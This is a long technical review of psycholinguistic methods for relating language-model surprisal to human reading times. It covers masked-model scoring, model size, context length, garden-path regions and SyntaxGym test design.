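| Token | Hide only this token | Hide this token and later ones in the word | Hide the whole word |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.9 (0.15 bits) | 0.002 (8.97 bits) | 0.002 (8.97 bits) |
| ##uven | 0.9 (0.15 bits) | 0.5 (1.00 bit) | 0.001 (9.97 bits) |
| ##ir | 0.98 (0.03 bits) | 0.98 (0.03 bits) | 0.005 (7.64 bits) |
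| Total | 0.33 bits | 10.00 bits | 26.58 bits |

Suppose the same model gives "ticket", a single token, a probability of 0.03 in this position, or 5.06 bits. With the first method, "souvenir" looks much more predictable than "ticket", only because the tokeniser has split "souvenir".

Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, recommend the second method. For a word with tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$, and with $c$ standing for all the other words on both sides, the score is

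$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(x_i \mid c,\, x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$$

The model predicts each token with the earlier pieces of its word visible and the later pieces hidden, as in a left-to-right model. Hiding the whole word penalises long words too heavily, because the model must then predict "##uven" without the preceding "so" as context.

Kauf and Ivanova compared the methods on 782 pairs of short English sentences, in which BERT's tokeniser split about a fifth of the words. With the original method, sentences with more tokens tended to get better scores, although longer sentences should on average be less probable. The second method reversed this tendency, and its scores followed word frequency and GPT-2's sentence scores more closely. The benefit was much smaller on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences in which a model should prefer the acceptable one. Accuracy rose by only 0.2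 to 1.3 percentage points, probably because the two sentences in a pair usually differ by a single word, so most of the error affects both equally.

With this remedy, three mask symbols in a row reveal how many tokens the model must fill in, which excludes any candidate of a different length. All the sentence's later words also remain visible to the model. Kauf and Ivanova tested the method only on English, and they warn that it may not work as well for agglutinative languages, where words have more tokens.

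### Why later words hide the difficulty

In "While the boy drank the milk spilled onto the floor", many readers take "the milk" as what the boy drank, until "spilled" rules that out. A comma after "drank" prevents the mistake, so the sentence with the comma can serve as the control. The garden-path effect is the extra time readers spend at "spilled" and the words after it when the comma is missing.

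In "While the boy drank the milk spilled onto the floor", a left-to-right model predicts "spilled" from only the words before it, which are also all the reader has seen. If the model also treats "the milk" as the object of "drank", it gives "spilled" a higher surprisal without a comma after "drank" than with one. A masked model also uses "onto the floor", which makes a verb like "spilled" likely with or without the comma. The difference in surprisal between the two versions can therefore shrink or disappear at the word where readers slow down.

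Some of the extra surprisal may fall on an earlier word. The model's score for "drank" is conditioned on "the milk spilled", and the missing comma may make the verb less probable. Readers have no reason to slow down there. A total for the whole sentence might still distinguish the two versions, but studies of garden-path sentences compare reading times at particular words. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026), for example, compares them at the disambiguating word and the two words after it. A score that shifts the extra surprisal to other words can't be used for that comparison.

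### Hiding everything to the right

To hide the later words from the model, Kauf and Ivanova tried masking the target token and every token after it. With the large version of BERT, this gave 59.8 per cent accuracy on BLiMP, where guessing would give 50, compared with 85.0 for their recommended method. With the large version of RoBERTa, it gave 80.4 per cent, compared with 87.5. With this masking, the model sees only the preceding words, as the formula requires, but its estimates are worse, probably because long runs of masks are rare in training. The masks also show how many tokens are still to come, which a reader in a self-paced experiment doesn't know.

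The other option is to cut the sentence off and put a single mask at the end. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues did this with RoBERTa and compared it with two left-to-right models of similar size, GPT-2 and Pythia. They used human cloze responses to 3,085 sentence openings, about 52,000 different responses in total. Both left-to-right models' probabilities correlated more strongly with people's answers than RoBERTa's did, and Pythia's correlation was the highest, at 0.45.

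RoBERTa may also be treating the end of the input as the end of the sentence. For an opening that breaks off after "suffering from the effects of", its top guesses include "deforestation", "pollution" and "erosion", while Pythia's first two are "the" and "a", which could not end the sentence. This would have little effect on this cloze test, since most of the missing words were the last in their sentences. But it could badly distort scores in running text, where most words are followed by others.

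Buxó-Lugo and colleagues caution that the models also differ in training data and architecture, so the result doesn't show that left-to-right training makes a model more human-like. They also complain that psycholinguists have largely abandoned masked models without a theoretical reason. For reading times, Levy's derivation provides a reason, because it ties effort to a word's probability given only the words before it. A masked model could in principle estimate that probability with its right-hand context removed, but a left-to-right model is trained to estimate it directly.

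### The dispute over multilingual BERT

Researchers have disputed which model to use when testing whether surprisal predicts reading times outside English. In *The Effects of Surprisal across Languages*, de Varda and Marelli (2022) took eye-tracking data in twelve languages from MECO and scored the words with multilingual BERT, which was trained on more than a hundred languages. They controlled for the length and frequency of the current and previous words. Pseudo-surprisal significantly predicted gaze duration in eight languages, but not in English, Russian, Spanish or Turkish. When they analysed all the languages together, the effect was significant for first fixation duration, gaze duration and total time.

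They concluded that surprisal is a strong predictor across languages. They also took the effect on first fixations as evidence that it comes from readers predicting words, rather than from trouble fitting them into the sentence afterwards. That second conclusion is hard to defend with these scores, because a word that fits well with what follows gets a low pseudo-surprisal even if nobody could have predicted it from what came before.

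Wilcox and colleagues objected that such scores are not plausible estimates of a reader's surprisal, and so can't properly test whether surprisal causes longer reading times. Readers take in up to about 14 characters to the right of the word they are looking at, but they get little linguistic information from the far end of that range. The identity of later words therefore can't have much influence on how long the eyes first rest on a word. Wilcox and colleagues blamed the missing effects on the method, and their own results, from a left-to-right model, had no such gaps. They described the paper's conclusion less fairly, as doubt that surprisal predicts reading times consistently across languages.

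A year later, de Varda and Marelli (2023) published results that support the objection. In *Scaling in Cognitive Modelling*, they tested four sizes of XGLM, a multilingual left-to-right model, on ten of the MECO languages. Surprisal significantly predicted gaze duration in every language at every model size. They noted that these results were more solid than their earlier ones and advised using left-to-right models to study how predictability affects reading.

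The table compares the two papers' results for the four languages that showed no significant effect in the 2022 paper. Each effect is the change in gaze duration, in standard deviations, for a change of one standard deviation in the score. The 2023 figures come from the smallest XGLM model.

| Language | Share of words kept in 2022 | Effect with multilingual BERT | Effect with XGLM |
|---|---|---|---|
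| English | 77% | 0.011 | 0.066 |
| Russian | 48% | 0.017 | 0.088 |
| Spanish | 76% | 0.008 | 0.055 |
| Turkish | 36% | 0.021 | 0.088 |

The effect at least doubled in all nine languages that the two papers share. The type of model may not explain all of the increase, because the methods also changed. In 2022 de Varda and Marelli discarded every word that the tokeniser split, arguing that the chain rule doesn't apply to masked models. In 2023 they kept those words and summed their tokens' surprisals. They also controlled for two previous words instead of one.

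Having fewer words can't by itself explain the missing effects. Surprisal had no significant effect on gaze duration in English and Spanish, which kept the largest shares of their words, but it did in Korean, which kept only 23 per cent. The discarded words were mostly rare, though, and rare words tend to have the highest surprisals, so losing them may have made the relation harder to detect. A cleaner test would score the same words with both kinds of model and use the same regression for each. Neither paper did this, so how much worse a masked model does is still uncertain, although the theoretical objection doesn't depend on the answer.

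### Where masked scores are useful

Using the context on both sides of a word helps when judging whether a whole sentence is acceptable. On BLiMP, Salazar and colleagues found an accuracy of 86.5 per cent for the large version of RoBERTa and 82.6 per cent for a GPT-2 model of similar size, against 88.6 per cent for people. One pair tests whether "have" or "has" belongs in "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill have resembled those photographs". BERT gave the correct version the higher score, while GPT-2 scored the version with "has" higher, perhaps because of the singular name just before the verb. Masked scores also helped to choose between candidate transcriptions of speech. Rescoring with RoBERTa cut the share of wrong words in clear recordings from 7.26 to 5.05 per cent, compared with 5.30 per cent for GPT-2.

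Masked scores for single words are also usable if the comparison keeps the surrounding sentence fixed. In *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020) put either "airplane" or "table" before "I want to become a ___" and compared BERT's scores for "pilot". They used word pairs from priming experiments, in which people respond faster to a target word when a related word comes before it. BERT also assigned the target a higher probability after a related word, mainly when the sentence itself gave few clues. Any words after the target were the same in both conditions, so they couldn't have caused the difference. The experiment measures how BERT responds to a cue and doesn't predict how long a reader would spend on "pilot".

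*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes GPT-BERT, a single network trained on both masked and left-to-right prediction. The network predicts a masked token from the position just before that token, as a left-to-right model does. Running one such network both ways on the same reading data would separate the effect of later context from differences in training data and architecture.

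The distinction also matters for shared benchmarks. The 2026 BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models trained on limited text, includes self-paced reading and eye-tracking data in its evaluation. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) adapts both a GPT-type and a masked model to that evaluation. If the masked model's scores use later words, a difference between two such models could reflect the context each had rather than how well each matches human readers.

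## Choosing the language model

Researchers can choose from hundreds of left-to-right models, and the one that predicts text best may not be the one that predicts reading times best. Text prediction is usually measured by perplexity, which is two to the power of a model's average surprisal in bits per token. A model that averages 6 bits has a perplexity of 64, so it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens. If readers' expectations follow the statistics of their language, a model with lower perplexity should also predict reading times better. This holds for weak models, but among strong ones the relation often reverses.

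### Models trained on modest amounts of text

Goodkind and Bicknell (2018), in *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function*, compared seven models. Four were n-gram models, which estimate a word's probability from the n − 1 words before it by counting sequences in a large text. A trigram model, for example, uses two preceding words:

$$p(w_t \mid w_{t-2}, w_{t-1}) \approx \frac{\text{count}(w_{t-2}\,w_{t-1}\,w_t)}{\text{count}(w_{t-2}\,w_{t-1})}$$

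A bigram model uses one preceding word, and a unigram model uses only the word's own frequency. When a sequence never occurs in the training text, the model falls back on shorter ones. The fifth model was an LSTM, a neural network that takes in one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far. The last two blended the LSTM with a 5-gram model.

Goodkind and Bicknell trained all seven models on about 800 million words of news and tested them on 289,726 gaze durations from the Dundee newspaper corpus. Perplexity fell from 291 for the bigram model to 73 for the better blend, and the gain in log-likelihood from adding surprisal rose from 151 to 284. Plotted against perplexity, the gains lay close to a straight line ($R^2$ = 0.94), but this fit rests on only seven models, some of them nearly identical. The LSTM was also an exception, with a much lower perplexity than the 5-gram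 model (113 against 169) but almost the same gain (231 against 228).

Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, trained more than two dozen models of four types on up to 42 million tokens and tested them on the Dundee, Brown and Natural Stories corpora. Models with lower perplexity again tended to have higher predictive power, but the type of model also mattered. On Dundee, 5-gram models trained on the smaller datasets had about twice the perplexity of the neural models but predicted gaze durations better.

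### The reversal

Japanese gave the first clear evidence that models with lower perplexity don't always predict human reading better. In *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2021) trained 111 models each in English and Japanese, varying the type of model, the amount of text and the length of training. In English, the rank correlation between perplexity and how well a model predicted human reading was −0.87, consistent with earlier work. In Japanese it was −0.68 among models with a perplexity above 400, but +0.53 among those with lower perplexity, so in that group the models that predicted text better tended to predict reading worse. The Japanese model that best predicted reading was an LSTM trained on a tenth of the available text for 1,000 updates, while others were trained for up to 100,000.

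Kuribayashi and colleagues looked for the cause in Japanese itself. Gaze durations vary more within a Japanese sentence than within an English one, and longer training made the models' surprisals more uniform within a sentence. However, the Japanese data had only 6,009 gaze durations, compared with 214,955 in English, and each region was a whole phrase. The same reversal later appeared in English too, which made an explanation specific to Japanese less necessary.

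Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 English transformer models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, can draw directly on any earlier token in the context. The models ranged from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In every family, the smallest model best predicted both the self-paced reading times of Natural Stories and the go-past times of Dundee, and the fit got worse as size increased. This trend was significant in five of the six combinations of family and dataset, and just missed significance for GPT-2 on Natural Stories.

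These results are consistent with the earlier ones if fit first rises and then falls. Oh and Schuler noted that the small models of 2020 generally predicted reading times less well than any of their 17 models. In a follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), they varied model size and training data separately and found that most models of current size fit best after about two billion training tokens. The models of 2018 and 2020 were trained on less text than that, so their fit was still rising. This explains the Japanese reversal less well, because the training text there was only 146 million tokens.

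Smaller models tend to do better, but there are exceptions. When Riccio and Maturo ran ten models on eight English corpora, the gain from surprisal shrank as model size increased in 18 of 24 comparisons within a family. Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026) found in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* that GPT-2 Medium consistently predicted reading times in OneStop better than GPT-2 Small, although earlier work had treated GPT-2 Small as the best model for English.

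### Rare words

Oh and Schuler found that large models predicted reading times especially poorly for names, other nouns and adjectives. On these words, the largest models' surprisals were typically more than 2 bits below the smallest models', and the regressions predicted reading times that were too short. A large model easily predicts "Presley" after "Elvis", for example, but readers tend to spend extra time on names.

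The regression then spreads these errors to other words. Suppose readers spend an extra 20 milliseconds on a name and 6 on a conjunction. A small model that assigns them 10 bits and 3 bits fits both at 2 milliseconds per bit. A large model assigns the name only 6 bits and the conjunction still 3, so at the same rate the prediction for the name is only 12 milliseconds. Raising the rate to 3 milliseconds per bit increases that to 18, but it also increases the prediction for the conjunction to 9, which is too long. Oh and Schuler found this pattern in their data, where the regression overpredicted reading times on conjunctions and on verbs such as "can" and "must".

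Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, divided the words of four corpora into fifths by frequency and found that larger models' disadvantage in predicting reading times was greatest in the rarest fifth. They also tracked the Pythia models through training. Models of all sizes gave similar surprisals for the first 1,000 batches. From 2,000 batches onwards, the larger models gave lower surprisals, mainly on rare words, and their fit to reading times on those words worsened faster. Memorisation of the test passages is a less likely cause, since later work still found larger models fitting reading times worse after those passages had been filtered out of the training text.

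*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) attributes the mismatch to two kinds of memory. A large model remembers far more of its training text than a person could, and has exact access to everything earlier in the passage. Using smaller or less thoroughly trained models would address the first problem, and limiting the context would address the second. Both kinds of memory seem to contribute to the mismatch. When Oh and colleagues cut the context of the Pythia models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens, the surprisal of rare words rose most in the larger models, which had evidently been using more of the distant text. The larger models had also learned stronger associations between neighbouring words.

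### Resemblance to n-gram models

In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy propose a more general explanation, that reading times in ordinary text mostly reflect short-range word statistics. If so, a neural model should fit reading times best while its predictions still resemble those of a bigram or trigram model. Neural models go through this stage early in training, before they learn more complex patterns.

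Their reason is the speed of reading. The eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and programming the movement takes at least 110 milliseconds of that time. The reader may therefore decide to move on before fitting the previous word into the sentence. A prediction based on the last word or two only requires the reader to have recognised them.

Michaelov and Levy first correlated n-gram surprisals with reading times in Provo. Unigram and bigram surprisals correlated best, and the correlation fell with each longer n-gram. They then took neural models at many points in training and measured how closely each model's surprisals matched n-gram surprisals and how closely they matched reading times. These two measures rose and fell together. For the Pythia models, the match to bigram surprisals and the match to gaze durations in Provo had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was nearly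 as high for two other model families and for GECO, in which 14 people read a novel.

These figures are raw correlations, without controls for word length and frequency, so a model could do well on this test largely by tracking frequency. Michaelov and Levy also accept that context from further back than an n-gram covers can matter, especially in sentences built to be difficult, and they cite evidence that stronger models are better at predicting other measures of language processing.

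### Three Chinese corpora

In October 2026, Zhu, Xu and colleagues published a more demanding test, *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*. They trained five Chinese models, called Chinese-Pythia, with between 14 million and 1.4 billion parameters. All five used the same design and the same 30 billion tokens, so differences between them come from size alone. The reading data came from three eye-tracking corpora: GECO-CN (a detective novel), HKP (news reports) and the Chinese part of MECO (encyclopedia texts). The regressions controlled for word length and frequency.

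Two earlier studies had found no reliable effect of surprisal on Chinese reading times. Zhu and colleagues found one in all three corpora, at every model size and for every measure. They suggest that one of the earlier studies missed it because its samples were small and its models were not trained mainly on Chinese.

The table gives the gain in log-likelihood for gaze duration, averaged over the later part of training. The totals grow with the amount of data, so only values in the same row can be compared.

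| Corpus | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN | 990 | 1,086 | 1,206 | 1,249 | 1,322 |
| HKP | 221 | 237 | 227 | 179 | 170 |
| MECO | 99 | 82 | 81 | 54 | 28 |

Larger models fit better on some corpora and worse on others, so a study using only one of these corpora could have reached either conclusion about model size. For the novel, every increase in size improved the fit. For the encyclopedia texts, the largest model's gain was little more than a quarter of the smallest model's. The news reports fell in between, with the best fit at 70 million parameters. The effect of size also depended on the reading measure. In HKP, the gain for first fixation duration dropped from 135 to 78 between the smallest and largest models, while the gain for total time rose slightly, from 365 to 396.

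The n-gram account explains only part of this. In HKP and MECO, the models' fit declined as their surprisals diverged from trigram surprisals, as Michaelov and Levy would predict. However, the largest model diverged as much in GECO-CN as in HKP but lost only 1 per cent of its peak gain for gaze duration in GECO-CN, compared with 27 per cent in HKP. GECO-CN is the only narrative among the three, so genre may explain the difference, but so may anything else peculiar to that corpus.

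### Shortening the context

If large models use too much of the preceding text, hiding some of it should make them more like readers. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* by varying the context from a whole sentence down to a single preceding word. For GPT-2 XL on the Dundee corpus, the shortest context raised predictive power from 5.6 to 7.4 thousandths of a nat per observation. GPT-2 Small improved less, from 6.9 to 7.6, which nearly closed the gap between them. The smallest English models hardly changed, while all the Japanese models improved.

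Kuribayashi and colleagues trained some of the models on text cut into fragments and shuffled, to check whether starting in the middle of a sentence was distorting their predictions. The advantage of a short context was clearer in these models.

The models in that experiment had at most one sentence of context. Kajikawa and colleagues tested contexts of up to 1,023 tokens, using GPT-2 models and four English datasets. In most of the data, the fit had a small peak at two to four tokens, got worse as the context grew towards 20, and then improved again. The fit was best with about 500 to 1,000 tokens. The exceptions were the maze task, which showed no early peak, and Provo, whose passages are too short to show much of the later improvement.

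Part of the benefit of a long context seems to come from keeping track of people and things. Kajikawa and colleagues replaced repeated mentions of people and things in the models' input with pronouns, and compared the resulting surprisals with reading times for the original text. The replacement reduced the advantage of a long context by 20 to 40 per cent, substantially more than a comparison edit did. Readers apparently rely heavily on the last few words and also remember what the text is about, and no single cut-off in context length captures both.

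A short context is also useless for many controlled experiments. In "While the boy drank the milk spilled onto the floor", a model that has only "milk" as context gives "spilled" the same surprisal whether or not a comma follows "drank", so it predicts no garden-path effect. It is safer to keep the full context and add word frequency and bigram surprisal to the regression as separate predictors.

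### Predicting reading times from inner layers

A transformer computes its prediction in a series of steps called layers. Each layer revises a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and the last one produces the probabilities. Some researchers have recently tested whether earlier layers match human readers better than the last one does.

In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) used the whole list of numbers from each layer as predictors, 768 in GPT-2 Small and 2,048 in a multilingual model. In English, the early layers predicted first fixation and gaze duration better than surprisal did. For total time, surprisal was often as good or better. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, surprisal and other single-number measures often did as well as the full lists or better. Hundreds of predictors can also pick up word length, frequency and much else,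 so a better fit doesn't show that an early layer works like a reader. Riccio and Maturo cite a finding that untrained networks of the same size reproduce much of the fit.

Riccio and Maturo add one number per word, which they call its resolution depth. They estimate the word's surprisal at every layer and calculate how deep in the network, on average, the estimate changes. Two words can end with the same surprisal even if the estimate settles early for one and late for the other. Words whose estimates settled late took longer to read, as did the words after them. The effect was tiny, about 2 per cent of the gain from surprisal itself. For GPT-2 it depended on a single corpus, OneStop, and for Pythia on Natural Stories, so there is little reason to expect it in a new dataset.

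If the effect is real, it could mean that the final layer's probability is a poor estimate of the reader's, or that effort depends on something besides probability, contrary to Levy's bottleneck. The final layer remains the better choice for most studies because it is the only one trained to give the probability that the theory requires, and because choosing among 12 or 48 layers adds another way to find a good fit by chance.

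### Disagreement at a single word

All these comparisons average over thousands of words. An experiment on a particular construction depends on surprisal at one word in each sentence, and a model's average fit is a poor guide to its surprisal at that word. Wilcox and colleagues also gave their 2020 models 34 tests of English grammar. After controlling for perplexity, they found no significant relation between a model's score on these tests and how well it predicted reading times.

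von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, examined agreement attraction, in which a nearby noun makes the wrong form of a verb seem less wrong. Readers slow down at "were" in "the slogan on the poster unsurprisingly were", because the subject is singular. They slow down less if "poster" is plural. The effect is reliable only when the subject is singular and the verb is wrong, and a good model should reproduce the absence of the effect elsewhere as well as its presence here.

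The study covered eleven transformers from four families, with up to 4 billion parameters. All eleven predicted the effect for sentences like the one about the slogan, and the plural noun lowered the verb's surprisal by 2.4 bits on average. Nine also predicted a reduction when the subject was plural and the verb was wrongly singular. Reading experiments haven't shown this reduction, but few have tested that case.

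The models' predictions differed when the verb was inside a relative clause, as in "the marines who the officer want to promote". Readers show the same pattern here as before, but none of the eleven models reproduced all of it. Eight predicted the basic effect, and the three XGLM models did not. In correct sentences with a singular subject, where readers show no effect, some models predicted easier processing with a plural noun, some predicted harder processing, and others predicted no difference.

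Yet the same models' surprisals at these verbs were strongly correlated, at between 0.68 and 0.95 for each pair of models. Models can correlate this strongly and still make opposite predictions because most of the variation comes from differences between verbs and between right and wrong forms. Suppose two models give surprisals from 5 to 17 bits and rank the verbs almost identically. If the plural noun adds half a bit in one model and subtracts half a bit in the other, the models make opposite predictions about the experiment, but the correlation between them barely changes.

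### Fixing the choice and reporting agreement

Researchers should name their main model, including its exact version, before they look at the reading times. Chinese-Pythia, for example, comes in five sizes, each saved at 40 points in training, which gives 200 sets of surprisals for each corpus. Anyone who picks the best of them will overstate how well surprisal predicts reading times. Researchers who have to choose a model by its fit should do so on separate reading data.

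For English, GPT-2 Small is a reasonable main model, since it usually fits well and many published results use it. Oh and Schuler advise against simply taking the largest model available. Studies of another language need a model trained mainly on that language, if one exists. The eleven models in the agreement study were all base models, with no further training to follow instructions. This restriction is sensible because such training changes the probabilities for reasons unrelated to predicting ordinary text.

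The main model's result then needs checking against models from other families. Several sizes of GPT-2 are not independent checks, because models in the same family are so highly correlated. In the sentences with "on the poster", correlations within a family were 0.93 or higher, while the lowest between families was 0.77. Von der Malsburg and Padó treated models in their regressions much like participants, so that the result wouldn't depend on any one model. They also recommend testing related constructions, and control sentences where no effect should occur.

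Such a study should report the difference in surprisal between conditions for each model, in bits, with its direction and a margin of error. Averaging across models can hide differences between them, and models whose surprisal values correlate can still predict effects in opposite directions. If the models predict opposite effects, finding or not finding the effect in readers isn't evidence for or against surprisal theory without an independent reason to trust one model over another.

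## Defining the region where a sentence is disambiguated

A garden-path experiment usually depends on measurements at one to three words in each sentence, called the disambiguating region. The first of these words is the critical word. A researcher who starts or ends the region in the wrong place can miss a real effect or measure an unrelated one.

### One sentence, word by word

The sentence "When the teacher left the room turned noisy within a minute" is temporarily ambiguous because "left" can be used with or without an object. Most readers take "the room" as the place the teacher left, until "turned" shows that it is the subject of the main clause. A comma after "left" removes the ambiguity, so the version with the comma serves as the control. Psycholinguists call this the NP/Z ambiguity, because the verb has either a noun phrase (NP) or nothing (zero) as its object.

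| Word | Without the comma | With the comma |
|---|---|---|
| left | may or may not have an object | has no object |
| the | begins the object of "left" or the subject of the main clause | begins the subject of the main clause |
| room | both readings survive, but the object reading is much more likely | is the subject of the main clause |
| turned | rules out the object reading | continues the main clause |
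| noisy, within | only one reading is left | only one reading is left |

The region starts at "turned", which would have no subject if "the room" were the object of "left". At "room", both readings are still possible. In a language that marks case on nouns, the form of "the room" might show which reading is correct, but in English the reader has to wait for the verb.

"Turned" does not completely rule out reading "the room" as the object of "left", because it can also be a participle, as in "When the burglars left the room turned upside down, the owner called the police". "Grew" would be a better choice because it can only be a past tense.

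The region should end after "within", two words past "turned", to catch spillover. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, used a region of this length for self-paced reading times from 2,000 people. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* points out that the largest effect in those data was on the first word after the critical one. A region of one word would have missed it. Extending the region to the end of the sentence would add words with little connection to the ambiguity, and readers slow down at the last word for other reasons.

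### Design rules

The region should contain the same words in the same order in every condition. If "turned noisy within" appears in both versions, its length and frequency can't explain a difference in reading time between them. Huang and colleagues extended this rule across three kinds of ambiguity. They wrote 24 matched sets of sentences, including this one:

- "The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained calm despite having asked for beef."
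- "The girl found (that) the lamb remained calm despite the absence of its mother."
- "When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained calm despite the sudden assault."

The words in brackets, or the comma, appear only in the control. All six sentences contain the same region, "remained calm despite", so researchers can also compare the size of the effect between constructions.

The conditions should differ only before the region, and by as little as possible. A comma adds no words, but "who was" moves the critical word two places later, and reading speed can change with position in the sentence. Futrell and colleagues kept the position constant when they tested whether a longer ambiguous stretch changes the effect. They compared "As the author studying Babylon in ancient times wrote the book grew" with "As the author wrote the book describing Babylon in ancient times grew". The extra words come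 before the ambiguity in the first sentence and inside it in the second, so "grew" is the twelfth word in both.

In the ambiguous version, nothing before the critical word should give the answer away. Several kinds of cue can do so:

- Punctuation: a comma after "left" settles the question at once.
- Case: in "When the teacher left she turned pale", "she" can't be an object, so the critical word is "she".
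- Agreement: in "the maid of the actresses who was hurting herself", "was" already shows that the relative clause describes the maid. A region that starts at "herself" comes too late.
- Plausibility: in "When the teacher left the moon turned red", few readers will believe that the teacher left the moon, so many will have doubts before they reach "turned".

The control sentence needs a cue that works in the task being used. Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects*, used two kinds of control for sentences such as "Before the recruiters could adapt the policy changed". One had a comma after "adapt", and the other gave the verb an object, "their strategies". In self-paced reading, the choice of control made no substantial difference. In the maze task, the garden-path effect was about a fifth as large with the comma control as with the object control. The comma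 appeared on both the correct word and the wrong alternative, so participants could ignore it when choosing, and many apparently did. A maze study with only comma controls would therefore have greatly underestimated the difficulty caused by the ambiguity.

Researchers should fix the region and the way of scoring it before they see the results. A three-word region can be scored in at least five ways: each word alone, the sum and the mean. If each score had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23 per cent. The real figure is lower because the scores overlap, but still well above 5 per cent. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* concentrates on the first spillover word because earlier data showed the largest human effect there. That choice favours finding a large gap between people and models. To guard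 against this, the paper also reports the other two words, which show the same pattern.

### Regions and predictions in SyntaxGym

Futrell and colleagues set out much of this method for language models in 2019. They called the critical region the "disambiguator" and marked it in every sentence. In "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle", it is "took off". They subtracted its surprisal with a comma after "scratched" from its surprisal without one. They also replaced "scratched" with "struggled", which can't take an object, so "the vet" can't be mistaken for one. If the extra surprisal comes from the ambiguity, it should be smaller with "struggled".

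All four models gave "took off" a higher surprisal without the comma. Only two, both LSTMs trained on large amounts of text, showed a significantly smaller effect after verbs like "struggled". In the other two, the comma may simply have made a main verb more likely, regardless of which verb came before the comma.

Another of their tests needed a longer region. "As the doctor studied the textbook" must be followed by a main clause, such as "the nurse walked into the office". To test whether the models had learned this, Futrell and colleagues summed the surprisals of all the words in the main clause, with and without "as" at the start of the sentence. A sum suits this test because no single word shows whether a main clause is present. They also tested sentences that stop after "textbook". The full stop should be more surprising when the sentence starts with "as", but only two of the four models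 showed a significant penalty.

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, gave the method a standard format and applied it to 34 sets of English sentences, called test suites. Researchers now use these suites through a platform called SyntaxGym. Each suite typically contains 20 to 30 items. An item is one sentence in several versions, called conditions, all with the same marked regions. A prediction is an inequality between the surprisals of regions in different conditions.

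The suite for the NP/Z ambiguity has four conditions:

- A: "As the ship crossed the waters remained blue and calm."
- B: "As the ship crossed, the waters remained blue and calm."
- C: "As the ship drifted the waters remained blue and calm."
- D: "As the ship drifted, the waters remained blue and calm."

The region is the single word "remained". With $S_A$ for its surprisal in condition A, and so on, a model passes an item only if all three of these hold:

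$$S_A > S_B, \qquad S_A > S_C, \qquad S_A - S_B > S_C - S_D$$

The first two inequalities require "remained" to become less surprising when either the comma or the verb removes the ambiguity. The last requires the comma to lower surprisal more when there is an ambiguity to remove. If a model assigns "remained" 12, 7, 8 and 6 bits in the four conditions, the comma lowers surprisal by 5 bits after "crossed" and 2 after "drifted", so the model passes. A model that assigns 12, 7, 11 and 5 bits fails, because the comma lowers surprisal by 5 bits after "crossed" but 6 after "drifted". Comparing only A and B would give the same 5-bit difference for both models.

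A model's score on a suite is the share of items it passes. Random guessing would pass about a quarter of the items across all the suites. Hu and colleagues also made harder versions of some suites by adding words before the region, so that "the waters" became "the waters of the Atlantic Ocean". They left the region unchanged, so the harder versions test whether a model's prediction holds over the extra distance.

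Some suites need more than one word in the region. After "The painting that the artist", the verbs should come in the order "painted deteriorated", because artists paint and paintings deteriorate. The suite compares the probability of this pair with that of "deteriorated painted". Comparing only the first verbs would mix the effect of verb order with the difference in the verbs' frequency.

Because an item is either passed or failed, the score does not reflect the size of the difference. Futrell and colleagues tested sentences such as "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet". Leaving out "who was" before "brought" added 3.6 bits at "tripped" in one model and 0.3 bits in another. Both differences satisfy the inequality. In *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans*, Wilcox, Vani and Levy (2021) applied the same kind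 of inequality to people's reaction times in 16 of the suites, using a version of the maze task. People did better than chance in 13 of them, and the models' scores were similar, but the sizes of the effects differed. A good SyntaxGym score is therefore evidence only that a model's surprisal changes in the right direction.

### One word, the sum or the mean

Suppose that removing the comma from the example sentence raises the surprisal of "turned" by 6 bits and lowers that of "noisy" and "within" by 1 bit each. The effect is then 6 bits at the critical word, 4 bits summed over the three words, and 1.33 bits averaged over them. All three values are correct, but they measure different quantities.

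The value for the critical word measures how much the missing comma lowers the probability of "turned". A value of six bits means "turned" is 64 times less probable without the comma. This is the best score for testing whether a model's predictions favour the reading that "turned" rules out.

Surprisals add along a sentence, so the sum measures the change in the probability of the whole string. A sum of 4 bits means that "turned noisy within" is 16 times less probable without the comma. The sum is the natural score for the total difficulty of a region, or when the evidence builds up over several words. It doesn't show where the difficulty arises, and a large effect at one word can cancel an opposite effect at another.

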